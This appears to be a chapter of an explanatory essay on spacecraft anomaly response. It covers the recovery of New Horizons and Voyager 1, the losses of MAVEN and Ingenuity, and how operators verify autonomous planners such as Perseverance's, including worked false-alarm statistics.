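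For most of the flight, safe mode was still the better choice. New Horizons could usually make a missed cruise observation later, and a spacecraft that carries on after a serious fault may make the damage worse. The team applied this reasoning to its two rehearsals, in 2012 and 2013, when the spacecraft ran large parts of the flyby sequence in flight. Because they could repeat a rehearsal, the engineers deliberately kept the ordinary rules, under which a major fault would have ended the run and put the craft into safe mode. But this meant that neither rehearsal tested the special rules that would protect the real flyby.

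The team also had to decide when to switch from one response to the other. Bowman explains that the team expected to need about four days to recover from a fault it had never seen, and most of the essential observations began three days before closest approach. It therefore started encounter mode seven days before closest approach, so that a spacecraft that entered safe mode just before the switch could still be ready in time. The July failure came three days before the switch, which left the team short of time but within what it had planned for.

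The four-day estimate held only for a fault that the onboard software could detect, and encounter mode also depended on rules written in advance. The spacecraft therefore sent home a sample of the best data from each instrument on 12 and 13 July, in case it did not survive the flyby.

It then turned away from Earth to make its observations and was silent for more than 21 hours. The team expected this silence, so they could not take it as a sign of trouble, as they had the missing signal on 4 July, or as a sign that all was well. One team member told Johns Hopkins APL (2020) that waiting for the signal on 14 July was more nerve-racking than the recovery ten days earlier, because nobody could change the outcome. The signal came on schedule at 8:53 p.m., and the telemetry showed a healthy spacecraft with the expected amount of data on its recorders.

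### Voyager 1's altered signal

On 16 October 2024 the Voyager 1 team sent a command to turn on a heater, for which the spacecraft should have had ample power. On 18 October the Deep Space Network could not find Voyager 1's signal. The heater command had triggered the spacecraft's fault protection, according to NASA.

Most of those two days was travel time. NASA put the distance at 24.9 billion kilometers the following month. Light covers about 299,792 kilometers in a second, so the one-way light time was

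24,900,000,000 ÷ 299,792 ≈ 83,060 seconds ≈ 23 hours 4 minutes.

Sending a command and receiving the first sign of its effect would therefore take 46 hours 8 minutes. If the gap was exactly 48 hours, signal travel took up 96 percent of it. NASA gives only the dates, so the gap may have been somewhat longer or shorter, but faster work on the ground could have saved very little time.

Voyager 1 normally transmits in the X-band, a range of radio frequencies. The team guessed that the fault protection had lowered the data rate to save power. This would also have changed the form of the signal, so the antennas would have been set to detect the wrong form. Engineers looked for the altered signal and found it later the same day. The spacecraft seemed stable, and the team started looking for the cause.

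On 19 October the signal appeared to stop completely. The team suspected that the fault protection had acted twice more, switching from the X-band transmitter to the lower-frequency S-band transmitter. Voyager 1 had not used its S-band transmitter to communicate with Earth since 1981. The S-band signal would be much fainter, and the team was not sure anyone could detect it from so far away, but engineers at the Deep Space Network found it.

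Both searches worked because the team knew what the fault protection was likely to do and could work out what kind of signal each action would produce. Someone who knew only that the usual signal was missing might have concluded that the transmitter or the whole spacecraft had failed. Bauer had used his knowledge of the recovery procedure to predict when a signal would appear, while the Voyager team had to work out which signal to look for.

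### Confirming the weaker link first

On 22 October, the team sent a command to confirm that the S-band transmitter was working, rather than immediately trying to turn the X-band transmitter back on. It reconnected with the spacecraft on 24 October.

The team did not want to risk using the X-band transmitter before it knew what had triggered the fault protection. That transmitter needs more power, so if the spacecraft was short of power, turning it on might have triggered the fault protection again. The spacecraft had already fallen back on its S-band transmitter, whose signal was barely detectable from Earth, and the team had no reason to expect a better fallback next time. By testing the S-band link first, the team confirmed that it had a working connection to return to.

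Relying on the S-band signal was cautious, but it was too weak to carry science data or detailed information about the state of the spacecraft. The engineers had to investigate what looked like a power problem without the readings they would normally use. Early in November they turned the X-band transmitter back on, and in the week of 18 November they resumed collecting data from the four working science instruments.

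NASA then explained why the fault protection had turned off the main transmitter. In the past, when the software sensed too little power, it would switch off equipment that the craft did not need for flight. But the operators had already turned off all of that equipment except the science instruments, so the software took the next power-saving step and switched from the X-band transmitter to one that used less power.

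The operators had made this response more likely over the years, each time they turned something off to save power. Their quick guesses show that they understood the rule, but they had not predicted that the heater would trigger it. Voyager 1 loses about 4 watts of generating capacity a year, and the team manages its power in fractions of a watt. The computer models that predict each system's power use are uncertain, partly because the components are so old, so a heater that fits within the power budget in the model can still draw more than the spacecraft has.

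The team had been managing power carefully that summer. In August it needed to warm a set of thrusters before using them. According to NASA, the team freed enough electricity by turning off one of the main heaters for up to an hour, rather than briefly turning off a science instrument that might not have come back on.

### How mission control divides the work

Researchers have studied anomaly response most closely in space shuttle mission control. In a 2006 passage quoted in Kitchen Soap's *Translations Between Domains* (2014), Woods and Hollnagel write that people act to keep the system safe ("safing") while they look for the source of the trouble so that they can correct it. In another passage on the same page, Woods and Patterson add that people have to change their plans as the consequences spread, and that points of no return determine how quickly they must act.

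For *Voice Loops as Coordination Aids in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, Patterson, Watts-Perotti and Woods watched flight controllers for more than 130 hours, during four missions and 27 simulations. About sixteen controllers sat in the front room, each responsible for one part of the shuttle, with more specialized staff in back rooms. The flight director weighed safety against the mission's goals and made the final decisions. Everyone could listen to one another's discussions over shared audio channels.

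On shuttle flight STS-62, the pressure in a fuel pump was higher than expected. The controller for mechanical systems proposed opening some valves to equalize the pressure, the flight director approved, and the astronauts opened them. The result made no sense, and four more attempts also gave contradictory results. Over several days, the controllers and the shuttle's engineers came up with nineteen possible explanations. They settled on water freezing and then thawing in the fuel line, which hardly affected the mission. A fuel leak, one of the alternatives, could have caused a fire during the return to Earth.

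Controllers can test explanations this way only if results come back quickly. If each of the five attempts had depended on the result of the one before, signal travel alone would have taken about 44 hours for New Horizons and more than nine and a half days for Voyager 1. Operators of distant spacecraft therefore have to do more of the reasoning before they send commands.

On STS-76, a hydraulic leak led the same kind of controller to recommend cutting the mission from seven days to three. Other controllers began listening to that team's discussions at once, which gave them extra time to work out what a shorter mission would mean for their own systems. Watts-Perotti and Woods (2009), in *Cooperative Advocacy*, compare this with the response in 2003 after debris struck the shuttle Columbia during launch. They argue that on STS-76 the groups checked one another's reasoning and kept the team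 from settling on one view too early. On Columbia, which was lost with its crew, the groups were fragmented and managers treated the strike as a side issue.

Watts, Woods and Patterson (1996) had similarly argued in *Functionally distributed coordination during anomaly response in space shuttle mission control* that teams with different jobs are less likely to become fixed on one mistaken idea. The argument is plausible, but the comparison with Columbia is weak evidence for it. The researchers who made the comparison knew which flight had ended in disaster, so hindsight bias may have affected their judgment. Two cases are also too few to show how often well-coordinated teams fail.

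The activities do not follow a fixed order either. Wu, Parisi and colleagues, in *Toward Enabling Safe Earth-Independent Mission Operations*, reconstructed the responses to five serious anomalies on Apollo flights and one on the International Space Station. They sorted each action by whether it stabilized the vehicle, gathered information, narrowed down the causes or applied a known remedy. The teams often returned to earlier kinds of work. Sometimes one person's experience shortened the process. When lightning struck Apollo 12 after launch, a controller recognized the pattern of jumbled telemetry from an earlier test and knew within minutes which unit was affected.

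The New Horizons team divided the work in a similar way, except that the spacecraft began the safeguarding before anyone on Earth knew of the problem. Hersman's engineers and Bauer diagnosed the problem, Bowman's team planned the recovery, and Stern decided what to sacrifice. Young's group assessed the scientific losses separately so that the people writing commands did not have to. Safeguarding continued on the ground, where the review board and simulator tests were partly meant to keep the recovery from causing another failure.

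Many of the engineers came in from their holiday weekend after the response had begun. *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control*, based on sixteen handovers during STS-76, examines how hard it is to bring such people up to date and what goes wrong when they miss something. A response that lasts for days requires handovers, because nobody can stay awake for all of it. Bowman's team planned rest periods but found them hard to enforce, and some people worked for days on two or three hours of sleep.

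### With and without a deadline

Voyager 1's signals took more than five times as long to travel as those of New Horizons, but its operators had time for more exchanges with the spacecraft. They had time for sixteen consecutive round trips between 18 October and 18 November. The New Horizons team had time for four. A long delay limits operators less when they have time to wait for many replies.

Both teams had to decide whether to return to equipment that the fault protection had stopped using. New Horizons was running on its main computer again within about 37 hours, while the Voyager team left the X-band transmitter off for roughly two weeks or more. The flyby deadline explains part of the difference, but the New Horizons engineers also had good telemetry and knew the cause within hours. It is hard to say what they would have done under the same deadline without knowing the cause. They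 might have stayed on the backup computer, which already had a copy of the core load, or relied on encounter mode to handle another restart.

The deadline also made it easier for the New Horizons team to set priorities. The team could give up three days of distant observations because the flyby was worth much more. The Voyager team had no single event to protect and would have gained little by risking the transmitter or an instrument to restore the data a week sooner.

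Waiting had a small drawback for Voyager 1, however, because the spacecraft's power supply keeps shrinking. It loses about 4 watts a year, or a third of a watt a month, which is significant when its operators are counting fractions of a watt. In February 2025 they turned off its cosmic ray instrument. Dodd said that if the team had not turned off an instrument on each of the two Voyagers, it would probably have had only a few more months before it had to end the mission.

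## MAVEN and Ingenuity: explaining a loss that can no longer be prevented

The New Horizons and Voyager 1 teams learned of trouble late, but their spacecraft could still respond to commands. Two NASA missions at Mars, the orbiter MAVEN and the helicopter Ingenuity, failed too quickly for their teams to intervene. MAVEN probably ran out of power within hours, and Ingenuity broke its rotor blades within seconds. By the time the teams understood what had gone wrong, they could only explain the losses to help later missions.

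### MAVEN passes behind Mars

MAVEN (Mars Atmosphere and Volatile Evolution) had orbited Mars since 2014, studying how the planet loses its atmosphere and relaying data from rovers on the surface. On 6 December 2025 it made a routine pass behind the planet, which blocks radio signals to Earth. According to NASA, telemetry from before the pass had shown every subsystem working normally, but the Deep Space Network did not detect a signal when the orbiter should have reappeared.

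Scientific American's *NASA's Mars mission MAVEN is lost forever* reports that the last detailed telemetry came on 4 December. If those are the normal readings NASA meant, a problem that did not affect the radio signal could have begun up to two days before the pass behind Mars. MAVEN circled the planet about 13 times in those two days. The published evidence does not establish that the trouble began behind Mars.

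### A fragment in a recording

An ordinary Deep Space Network receiver locks on to a spacecraft's radio frequency, follows it as it shifts, and decodes the telemetry as it arrives. It may fail to lock if the signal is weak, intermittent or at an unexpected frequency. An open-loop receiver records all the radio energy in a band of frequencies without locking on to a signal. Engineers can search the recording repeatedly later, using different assumptions about the signal.

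Radio scientists use open-loop recordings to study atmospheres, because a planet's air slightly changes the frequency of a signal passing through it. Shah (2026), in *NASA Ends MAVEN Mars Mission After Six Months of Silence*, traces the MAVEN fragment to such an experiment. According to Astronomy's *NASA fails to reestablish contact, decommissions MAVEN*, JPL engineers went back to the recordings and extracted scattered bits of usable telemetry.

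The fragment showed that MAVEN had come out from behind Mars in safe mode, turning at about 2.7 revolutions per minute, or once every 22 seconds. At that rate, an antenna fixed to the spacecraft could have swept past Earth repeatedly instead of staying pointed at it, which may be why the receivers detected no signal at the time and why so little telemetry survived.

Without the recording, investigators would have known only that contact was lost, which a failed transmitter or a dead computer would have explained equally well.

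Spinning does not necessarily harm a spacecraft. New Horizons turns five times a minute in safe mode by design, but it does not depend on sunlight for power. MAVEN did, and its designers had not meant it to rotate in normal operations (Kuthunur, 2026, *'Best. Mars. Mission. Ever.' Scientists hail MAVEN's legacy*). The review board that NASA later set up concluded that MAVEN could not recharge its batteries while spinning, and that its radio shut down when they ran out several hours later.

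No telemetry from those hours survives, so the board inferred from the spin and the loss of contact that the batteries had drained. The inference is strong, because a solar-powered craft that cannot keep its panels pointed at the Sun will run down its batteries, and nobody has heard from MAVEN since.

### Six months of trying

NASA announced in December that MAVEN had been rotating unexpectedly and that its orbit might have changed. A changed orbit would make recovery harder because operators use the predicted orbit to decide when to listen and at what frequency.

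On 16 and 20 December, the Curiosity rover photographed the part of the sky where MAVEN should have been, but the orbiter was not visible in the images. Scientific American treats this as apparent confirmation that the orbit had changed. The confirmation is weak unless the camera could be expected to detect the orbiter if it was there.

From 29 December to 16 January the Sun was between Earth and Mars, and NASA could not communicate with any of its spacecraft there. Before this period ended, Louise Prockter, the head of NASA's planetary science division, told scientists that recovery looked very unlikely. The team kept trying to reach MAVEN with the Deep Space Network and the large radio telescope at Green Bank, West Virginia, and sent commands meant to restart the spacecraft's computers.

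NASA convened the review board in February 2026 to assess these efforts and the probable state of the spacecraft. On 3 June it announced that MAVEN was unrecoverable and that the mission was over.

Operators could not attempt a rescue because they did not know MAVEN was spinning until engineers had analyzed the recordings, by which time the batteries were probably long empty. Light time, part of the earlier delay formula, would not have prevented a rescue. Even with Mars near its greatest distance from Earth, a signal took about 20 minutes each way, so several hours of battery life would have allowed several exchanges.

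Knowing sooner might not have helped either. Mike Moreau, the project manager, said the spin rate indicated a problem the spacecraft "probably couldn't recover from". NEAR survived a similar loss of pointing and power in 1998, but it steadied itself before its operators heard from it again.

### What made MAVEN spin

The board's preliminary findings explain why MAVEN went silent, but not why it started to spin. collectSPACE's *NASA declares MAVEN lost after Mars atmosphere mission falls silent* (2026) reports that investigators were still looking for the cause in June. NASA expected the board's final report later that year, but does not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

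The fragment records safe mode and the spin at the same moment, so it does not show which came first or whether the onboard software was to blame. The fault protection may have put MAVEN into safe mode because the spacecraft was already spinning. It may instead have responded wrongly to some other fault, causing the spin or making a small disturbance worse. Or one failure may have led to both the spin and safe mode.

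Earlier losses show that more than one of these is realistic. NASA's *Lunar Trailblazer Anomaly Review Board Report* (2025) lists many erroneous actions by onboard fault management among the things that went wrong with a small Moon orbiter. Mars Observer fell silent in 1993 as it approached Mars. According to *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss*, a summary from the American Institute of Physics, the board investigating the loss suspected a hardware failure in which oxidizer leaked through valves in the propulsion system and the resulting damage forced the craft into a spin.

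A change in MAVEN's orbit would be a useful clue, because spinning alone does not alter a spacecraft's path. If the orbit did change, something probably pushed on the craft, which could have been escaping gas, a collision or its own thrusters. The size and direction of the push might rule some of these out, but might not show why the thrusters fired if they were the source. Thrusters can fire because of a correct command, a mistaken command or a stuck valve.

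MAVEN had also had trouble tracking its orientation in early 2022, when both of its inertial measurement units, which sense how a craft is turning, appeared to fail. Engineers recovered one and then reprogrammed MAVEN to work out its orientation from the stars. The preliminary findings do not connect this earlier problem with the loss, though it is an obvious thing to investigate.

Shannon Curry, the mission's lead scientist, said in June that rovers might try again to photograph MAVEN later in the year. An image could help show how the craft had moved. MAVEN should stay in orbit for another 50 to 100 years, but nobody can get data from it by radio.

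### Ingenuity's last 32 seconds

Ingenuity was a 1.8-kilogram helicopter that traveled to Mars with the Perseverance rover, which relayed its data. JPL built it for up to five test flights in 30 days, but it made 72 flights in almost three years. Signals take minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, so software controlled every flight.

Flight 72, on 18 January 2024, was a short vertical hop. The Space Review reported that the previous flight had ended in an emergency landing on 6 January and that the team wanted to see exactly where the helicopter was. The table covers the flight and the evidence that came afterwards, based mainly on JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024).

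| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 to 19 s | Helicopter climbs to 12 meters, hovers and takes pictures |
| 19 s | Descent begins |
| about 20 s | Navigation system can no longer find enough ground features to track |
| by 32 s | Helicopter is on the surface and communication has stopped |
| 19 January | Team restores contact |
| 24 January | Images reveal severe rotor damage |
| 11 February | Helicopter films the shadows of its turning blades |
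| 24 February | Perseverance photographs the helicopter, with part of a blade about 15 meters away |
| 11 December | Engineers present their conclusions |

JPL dates the restored contact to 19 January, and Scientific American dates it to 20 January. On either date, the helicopter seemed to have survived, and the team hoped to fly it again until the images arrived.

### From bare sand to a hard landing

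*The Ingenuity Mars Helicopter Specified and Analyzed* (2025) explains that the software kept a running estimate of the helicopter's position, speed and orientation. It updated each estimate from the last one using motion sensors, a method called dead reckoning. Small sensor errors accumulate, so the estimate drifts. To correct the drift, the software tracked ground features across images from a downward-facing camera and combined the results with readings from the motion sensors and an altimeter.

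Over bare sand, the camera had too little to track. If the motion sensors have a constant acceleration error *b*, the speed estimate is off by roughly *bt* after *t* seconds without correction.

The landing on Flight 71 gives a limit for the error. Ingenuity touched down then at a horizontal speed of about 2.5 meters per second, which SpaceNews reports was five times what its designers had allowed for. The limit was therefore about 0.5 meters per second. On Flight 72, at most 12 seconds passed between the loss of features and the landing, so the error needed to reach the limit was

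0.5 ÷ 12 ≈ 0.04 meters per second squared,

or about 1 percent of Martian gravity. The real errors may have been quite different, since the camera could have supplied some good corrections or some bad ones.

A bad correction could be worse than none. In The Space Review's *The ongoing triumph of Ingenuity*, a manager at AeroVironment, which helped build the helicopter, suggests that Ingenuity may have begun to chase its own shadow. Because the shadow moves with the helicopter, software that treated it as fixed ground could have calculated that the helicopter was hardly moving when it was drifting.

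Slopes may also have contributed. The mission's navigation method assumed flat ground, according to *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry* (2024). Software that calculates speed from features moving across an image needs the distance to those features, because nearby ones cross the image faster than distant ones. On a slope, the flat-ground assumption makes some of those distances wrong. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, gave bland terrain as the root cause, "possibly in combination with high local slopes".

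### How the explanation of the damage changed

The first image of the damage showed the shadow of one blade with about a quarter of its length missing. Project manager Teddy Tzanetos and his colleagues thought the rotor had probably hit the ground.

The helicopter's computer, battery and cameras still worked, so the team planned a video of the blades turning. JPL's *Ingenuity's Navcam Reveals a Missing Rotor Blade* (2024) reports that one blade had come off the upper rotor entirely, apparently near the mast.

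By December 2024 the engineers had dropped the idea that the blades had struck the ground. All four blades had broken about a third of the way from the tip, which suggested that similar loads had acted on all of them, and a structural analysis found a weak point there. A ground strike would more likely have damaged the blades unevenly, especially as one rotor sat above the other.

In the sequence the engineers now think most likely, the helicopter came down on the side of a sand ripple while moving fast sideways. The impact made it pitch and roll sharply, and the bending loads snapped all four blades. The unbalanced rotors then shook so hard that the rest of one blade tore off at its root. The motors drew too much power, and communication stopped.

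The evidence is better for the start of this sequence than for the end. Telemetry recorded the loss of ground features as it happened. The engineers inferred the sideways speed from later photographs of the sand, which seemed to show that the helicopter had bounced and plowed through the surface. They used the damage and the structural analysis to work out how the blades broke, without any measurements of the loads at that moment.

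Grip said several scenarios fit the data. Fatigue from earlier flights, or unseen damage from Flight 71, could have weakened the blades so that they broke just before touchdown. In that case, poor navigation might still have caused the hard landing, but the landing would not have broken the blades.

One early report is consistent with this alternative but doesn't establish it. According to Live Science's *Ingenuity helicopter's final images reveal fatal rotor damage*, contact ended when the helicopter was about a meter above the ground. If broken blades cut off communication, they must have broken before touchdown. But the helicopter descended at roughly a meter per second, so losing only the last second of data would have the same effect, and Tzanetos said data had gone missing at the landing.

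A later study of the rotor also does not settle whether fatigue played a part. *Loads and Stresses on the Mars Helicopter Ingenuity Rotor* (Datta, Patil and Staruk, 2026) documents a computer analysis from the helicopter's design, which predicted that stresses in hover and forward flight would stay within the limits of the blade materials. This makes it less likely that a sound blade would break in ordinary flight. But those limits were for steady loads. The designers had little guidance on repeated loads, and the rotors turned more than 300,000 times in almost 129 minutes of flying.

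JPL said in December 2024 that NASA would publish a full technical report within weeks. The report does not appear to have come out, so outsiders cannot check the structural analysis or see how the engineers ranked the alternatives.

### Warnings from flights 70 and 71

Travis Brown, the chief engineer, said the navigation system was already "starting to struggle" on Flight 70, though its performance was still within the team's past experience. On Flight 71 the same trouble caused the emergency landing. The team therefore knew before Flight 72 that the terrain was difficult.

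Hindsight bias makes these warnings look clearer than they were, but the choice of flight is still open to question. A short vertical hop limits the time in the air and the distance traveled, but it also ends in a landing, and the landing twelve days earlier had gone wrong.

Ingenuity could not drive away from the sand, however, so the team could avoid another landing there only by ending the flights. Most of the team had told the AeroVironment manager that they would prefer to keep pushing the helicopter until it failed, because NASA had sent it to learn about flight on Mars. That was a reasonable risk for a craft that had already made 14 times as many flights as planned, but it would be much harder to defend for an orbiter that other missions depended on.

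### What a survivor can add

Ingenuity survived, so its engineers could test their first explanation, a ground strike. They requested another video, compared the four blades, and abandoned that explanation. MAVEN's investigators cannot get any more data from the spacecraft. They have one fragment of telemetry, some tracking data and the spacecraft's earlier records, and they have to choose between explanations by working out which would have produced that evidence.

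But photographs of the surviving helicopter's broken blades and the disturbed sand do not show what broke or moved first, and the data that would have shown this were lost at the landing. Another second of telemetry might have been more useful for answering that question than all the later pictures. MAVEN's fragment has a similar gap, since it shows the spacecraft's state after the trouble began but not how it got there.

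Grip compared the investigation with one on Earth, where investigators can usually use flight recorders and witnesses. The Ingenuity team recommended that future helicopters handle telemetry more robustly when something goes wrong. One way would be to store the last seconds of a flight in memory that survives a power failure, so the helicopter could send them once contact returned. This would not have saved Ingenuity, but it might have shown whether the blades broke before or after touchdown.

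### What later missions can change

The other main recommendation was to improve navigation over ground with few features. This matters more for the helicopters engineers are now considering. Mars Chopper, a concept without firm plans, would weigh about 20 times as much as Ingenuity, carry scientific instruments and fly up to 3 kilometers a day. A helicopter covering that much ground would be more likely to fly over bare sand, and its loss would be more serious.

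Some of this work was published before the engineers presented their findings. *Structure-Invariant Range-Visual-Inertial Odometry*, which appeared three months earlier, describes a navigation method that does not assume flat ground. The method is for a proposed helicopter that would explore cliffs and craters and start navigating by camera up to 12 kilometers above the surface. That helicopter would have needed such a method even if Ingenuity had landed safely. Flight 72 adds evidence that camera navigation can fail over bare ground, a problem that handling slopes better would not solve by itself.

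The open question about the blades also affects what designers should change. If a hard landing broke sound blades, better navigation would probably have prevented the damage. If fatigue had weakened them, a later helicopter would also need stronger blades or a limit on flying time. Testing for both would be cautious, since the evidence from Mars may never show which happened.

The useful lessons from MAVEN depend on what caused its loss, which nobody has yet identified. NASA plans to add a new relay orbiter at Mars in 2028, and its engineers would need to know whether to look at thrusters, sensors or fault-protection rules. The cause could matter sooner to the operators of Mars Odyssey and Mars Reconnaissance Orbiter, two older spacecraft that are still working and on which MAVEN's design was based. If these spacecraft share whatever failed on MAVEN, their operators may still have time to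 address it.

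## Judging a spacecraft that is meant to choose for itself

The MAVEN and Ingenuity teams knew that something had gone wrong because MAVEN was silent and Ingenuity had broken blades. Operators face a harder judgment when a healthy spacecraft sends good data showing that it did something they had not predicted. The unexpected behavior may be a fault, or the software may be working properly, as Deep Space 1's planner was when its search differed from the ground test.

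*Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft* (Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, 2021) explains that the usual method of comparing telemetry with a single prediction works because a fixed list of commands normally has one correct result. Software that reacts to what it finds can have many correct results.

Suppose operators ask a spacecraft to map a moon and photograph any plume (a jet of material rising from the surface) that its software detects. They predict its telemetry on the assumption that there is no plume. If the software detects one, the camera points elsewhere, the map takes longer, and the battery ends the day lower than predicted. Several readings now look wrong, although the spacecraft did what the operators wanted. Comparing the telemetry with the prediction can also falsely reassure them. If a badly set detector misses a plume, the telemetry will match the prediction almost perfectly.

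Operators of a spacecraft that makes its own choices need a predicted range of outcomes that they accept as normal. They have to work out what belongs in the range and how far a reading may stray before somebody investigates.

### An imaginary mission to Neptune

Castano's team, most of it at JPL, worked through these problems for a hypothetical mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. A signal from Neptune takes about four hours to reach Earth, the link carries little data, and each pass by Triton is short. If the spacecraft spotted a plume and waited for instructions, it would have left before they arrived. It has two cameras, a spectrometer, and an instrument for measuring plasma and particles. The study describes eight situations that would require its software to adapt, such as a storm on Neptune or a camera that resets partway through a map.

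Operators would begin by stating their intent. They would group their goals into campaigns and define how to measure each campaign's progress, for instance by counting it complete after ten plumes have been observed. They would also describe what might vary, such as how long each activity takes or how likely the camera is to fail, and they would rank the goals. Castano and colleagues point out that current missions do not write down how goals relate to one another, because teams settle this in discussion. Onboard software has no such discussion to rely on, so it needs explicit rules even for whether a new plume justifies interrupting mapping.

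Scientists could then ask for more observations than the spacecraft had time to make. They would rank the list instead of cutting it on Earth, and the software would fit in what it could.

To predict the outcomes, the team would first run a copy of the onboard planner on the most likely case, which gives a quick answer while people are still negotiating. The fuller prediction uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which simulates the spacecraft and its planner many times, each time with randomly chosen values for everything that might vary. The software then groups similar results and shows operators how often each group occurred.

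Such a set of predictions is only as good as its inputs. If the team ran 10,000 simulations, an outcome with a 1 in 10,000 chance of occurring in each one would be missing 37 percent of the time, and an outcome that nobody modeled would never appear. A spacecraft that matches none of the predictions may therefore be working properly, although the mismatch is a good reason to investigate.

### Two tools for reading the telemetry

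Castano and colleagues propose one tool for finding out what happened and another for finding out why. The first plots the telemetry against the clusters of predictions. An operator picks the cluster closest to what the spacecraft did and looks for differences within it. It can also list only the unexpected event records, including events that the cluster predicted but that are missing from the telemetry.

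The second tool shows the predicted tasks and the tasks the software carried out side by side, with messages about the software's decisions. Where possible, it adds a small preview of the image that led to a decision. The spacecraft could not send every image its software had examined, because engineering and science data share a limited link.

To fill some of the gaps, the team developed software that infers unmeasured quantities from telemetry and from models of the spacecraft, its surroundings and its planner. This matters most when a fault looks like an ordinary result. Suppose, in an invented case, that each pass has a 30 percent chance of bringing a plume into view and that a working detector catches 90 percent of them. The chance of ten passes with no detection is

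(1 − 0.30 × 0.90)¹⁰ ≈ 4 percent.

A detector with its threshold set too high might catch only 10 percent of plumes, and it would then have a 74 percent chance of finding nothing in ten passes. If operators had initially put the chance of a bad threshold at 5 percent, ten empty passes should raise it to about 47 percent, even though no single pass looked abnormal. But this result depends heavily on the assumed 30 percent chance of a plume on each pass, which is a guess about a little-known moon. If plumes are rarer than that, the detector may be fine.

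Much of this system was still a design in 2021.

| Part | State in the 2021 study |
|---|---|
| Screens for stating intent, reviewing predictions and reading telemetry | Mock-ups |
| Simulator of the spacecraft and its surroundings | Partly built |
| Software for running many simulations | Built |
| Inference software | Built, with small example models |
| Inferred values shown in the telemetry tools | Future work |
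| Automatic explanations and advice for people writing plans | Future work |

The team tested the mock-ups over three days with six people, two from the research team and four from JPL flight projects. A facilitator clicked through the screens at the participants' request. The participants planned observations of a newly discovered plume and older targets, then received invented telemetry in which the camera had reset. The spacecraft had photographed the new plume but only the less important of the older targets, which could easily look like a mistake in its priorities.

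The participants generally completed their tasks. They compared the telemetry with different clusters much as operators now compare it with one prediction. A spacecraft engineer thought the clusters could suggest what the planner had chosen before the detailed records arrived. The predictions also changed the negotiations. One scientist felt that a colleague's new observation had compromised their own, because the chance of getting theirs fell from almost 100 percent to 70 percent.

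The study is useful evidence that operators can work with several predictions at once. It does not show that they can tell a fault from a legitimate choice, because it reports what participants did and said, not how many hidden faults they caught. The scenario was also simple. Castano and colleagues expect realistic plans to produce 20 or more clusters, and say they would need better ways to group them.

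### Perseverance's planner

Since 5 October 2023, operators of the Perseverance rover on Mars have been judging a spacecraft that schedules its own activities. Before that, they sent it a master sequence with fixed times for waking, heating its equipment, working and sleeping, and they had to allow generously for activities that might run long. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of the older Curiosity rover in which activities took on average 28 percent less time than planners had set aside.

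Perseverance now receives a list of activities, each with a priority, an expected duration, a range of permitted times and any conditions, such as "after the drive". The Onboard Planner takes them in order of priority and puts each in a slot that satisfies these limits. Unlike Remote Agent, it never revises an earlier placement, which saves computing time but may not produce the best schedule. A companion program then starts activities early if the previous ones have finished and the equipment is warm, or delays them if something runs long. If events depart far enough from the schedule, the planner draws up a new one.

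The planner makes new schedules often. In *Trusted AI on Mars*, Chien (2025) counts 10,688 scheduling cycles in 656 sols (Martian days), or about 16 per sol. In a 2026 talk of the same name, Chien says the planner had run more than 400 plans over more than 700 sols by December 2025.

The rover usually does better than predicted on the ground. One drive in 2023 went 70 meters farther than expected and freed a whole sol for other work. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, mentions that the rover once filmed dust devils two hours early, at a better time for seeing them. The battery tends to stay fuller than the ground model predicts. Planners can mark extra activities as optional, to run only if there is enough time and energy. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of these optional activities ran successfully.

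Some of that success reflects pessimistic predictions. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) reports that optional activities often run even when the ground model would predict too little energy for them. The mission was using three power models and had not reconciled them.

### Limiting the choices instead of predicting them all

Perseverance's team first intended to validate plans by simulating the possible outcomes, finding the bad ones and preventing them, much as Castano and colleagues propose. Hazelrig's slides call this "Simulate the Multiverse." The team now simulates only the most likely case and responds to problems that actually occur.

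The team can do this because it has restricted what the planner may choose. Operators set when activities may run, any required order and which activities may overlap. For the first months, the ground tools automatically added further limits to every plan, so activities could move earlier or later but kept their order. Even now the team does not allow plans that branch into very different days, so that operators who planned a drive do not later find that the rover drilled a rock instead.

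This is also safer for the rover than it would be for a spacecraft at Neptune. Castano and colleagues note that a lander in trouble can usually stop and wait, while a spacecraft flying past a moon cannot. A mistake in Perseverance's predicted range might therefore waste only a day's work.

The team checks each plan on the ground with a scheduler called Copilot, which uses the same core method as the rover. A companion tool, Crosscheck, shows why an activity did not fit. *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020) described the ground tools as a way to predict the rover's schedule and help reconstruct it afterwards. A simulator built from real flight software then runs the whole plan, but its results can still differ from the rover's. Connell, Reich and colleagues (2025) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* that the simulator has to use predicted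 temperatures and battery charge, and that activities of different lengths trigger new schedules at different moments.

After the telemetry arrives, a dashboard shows how the schedule changed through the day. Another tool, AutoRML, rewrites the original plan with the latest times from the rover. With fixed sequences, teams could treat the plan they had sent as an adequate record of what ran and when. Now they need this "as-run" version to understand the day. They also use it to set up the next simulation, so an error in it could carry over into the next prediction.

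### Forty measurements and one false alarm

Even good predictions leave operators to decide how wide the range should be. Suppose a team checks 40 measurements after each day, and that in normal operation each has a 95 percent chance of falling within its range. If the measurements are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.87.

The team would be investigating a healthy spacecraft on almost nine days out of ten. Ranges that contain 99.9 percent of normal readings reduce this to

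1 − 0.999⁴⁰ ≈ 0.04,

or about one day in 25. But the wider ranges also let more real faults through. Assume that normal readings follow a bell curve and that a fault shifts one of them by three standard deviations, a standard deviation being a usual measure of spread.

| Range | Chance of a false alarm | Average false alarms per day | Chance that the shifted reading triggers an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
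| 95% | 87% | 2 | 85% |
| 99.9% | 4% | 0.04 | 39% |

The wider ranges would miss this fault on about six days out of ten. A real spacecraft also has thousands of measurements rather than 40. With 1,000 independent measurements, even 99.9 percent ranges would produce a false alarm on 63 percent of days.

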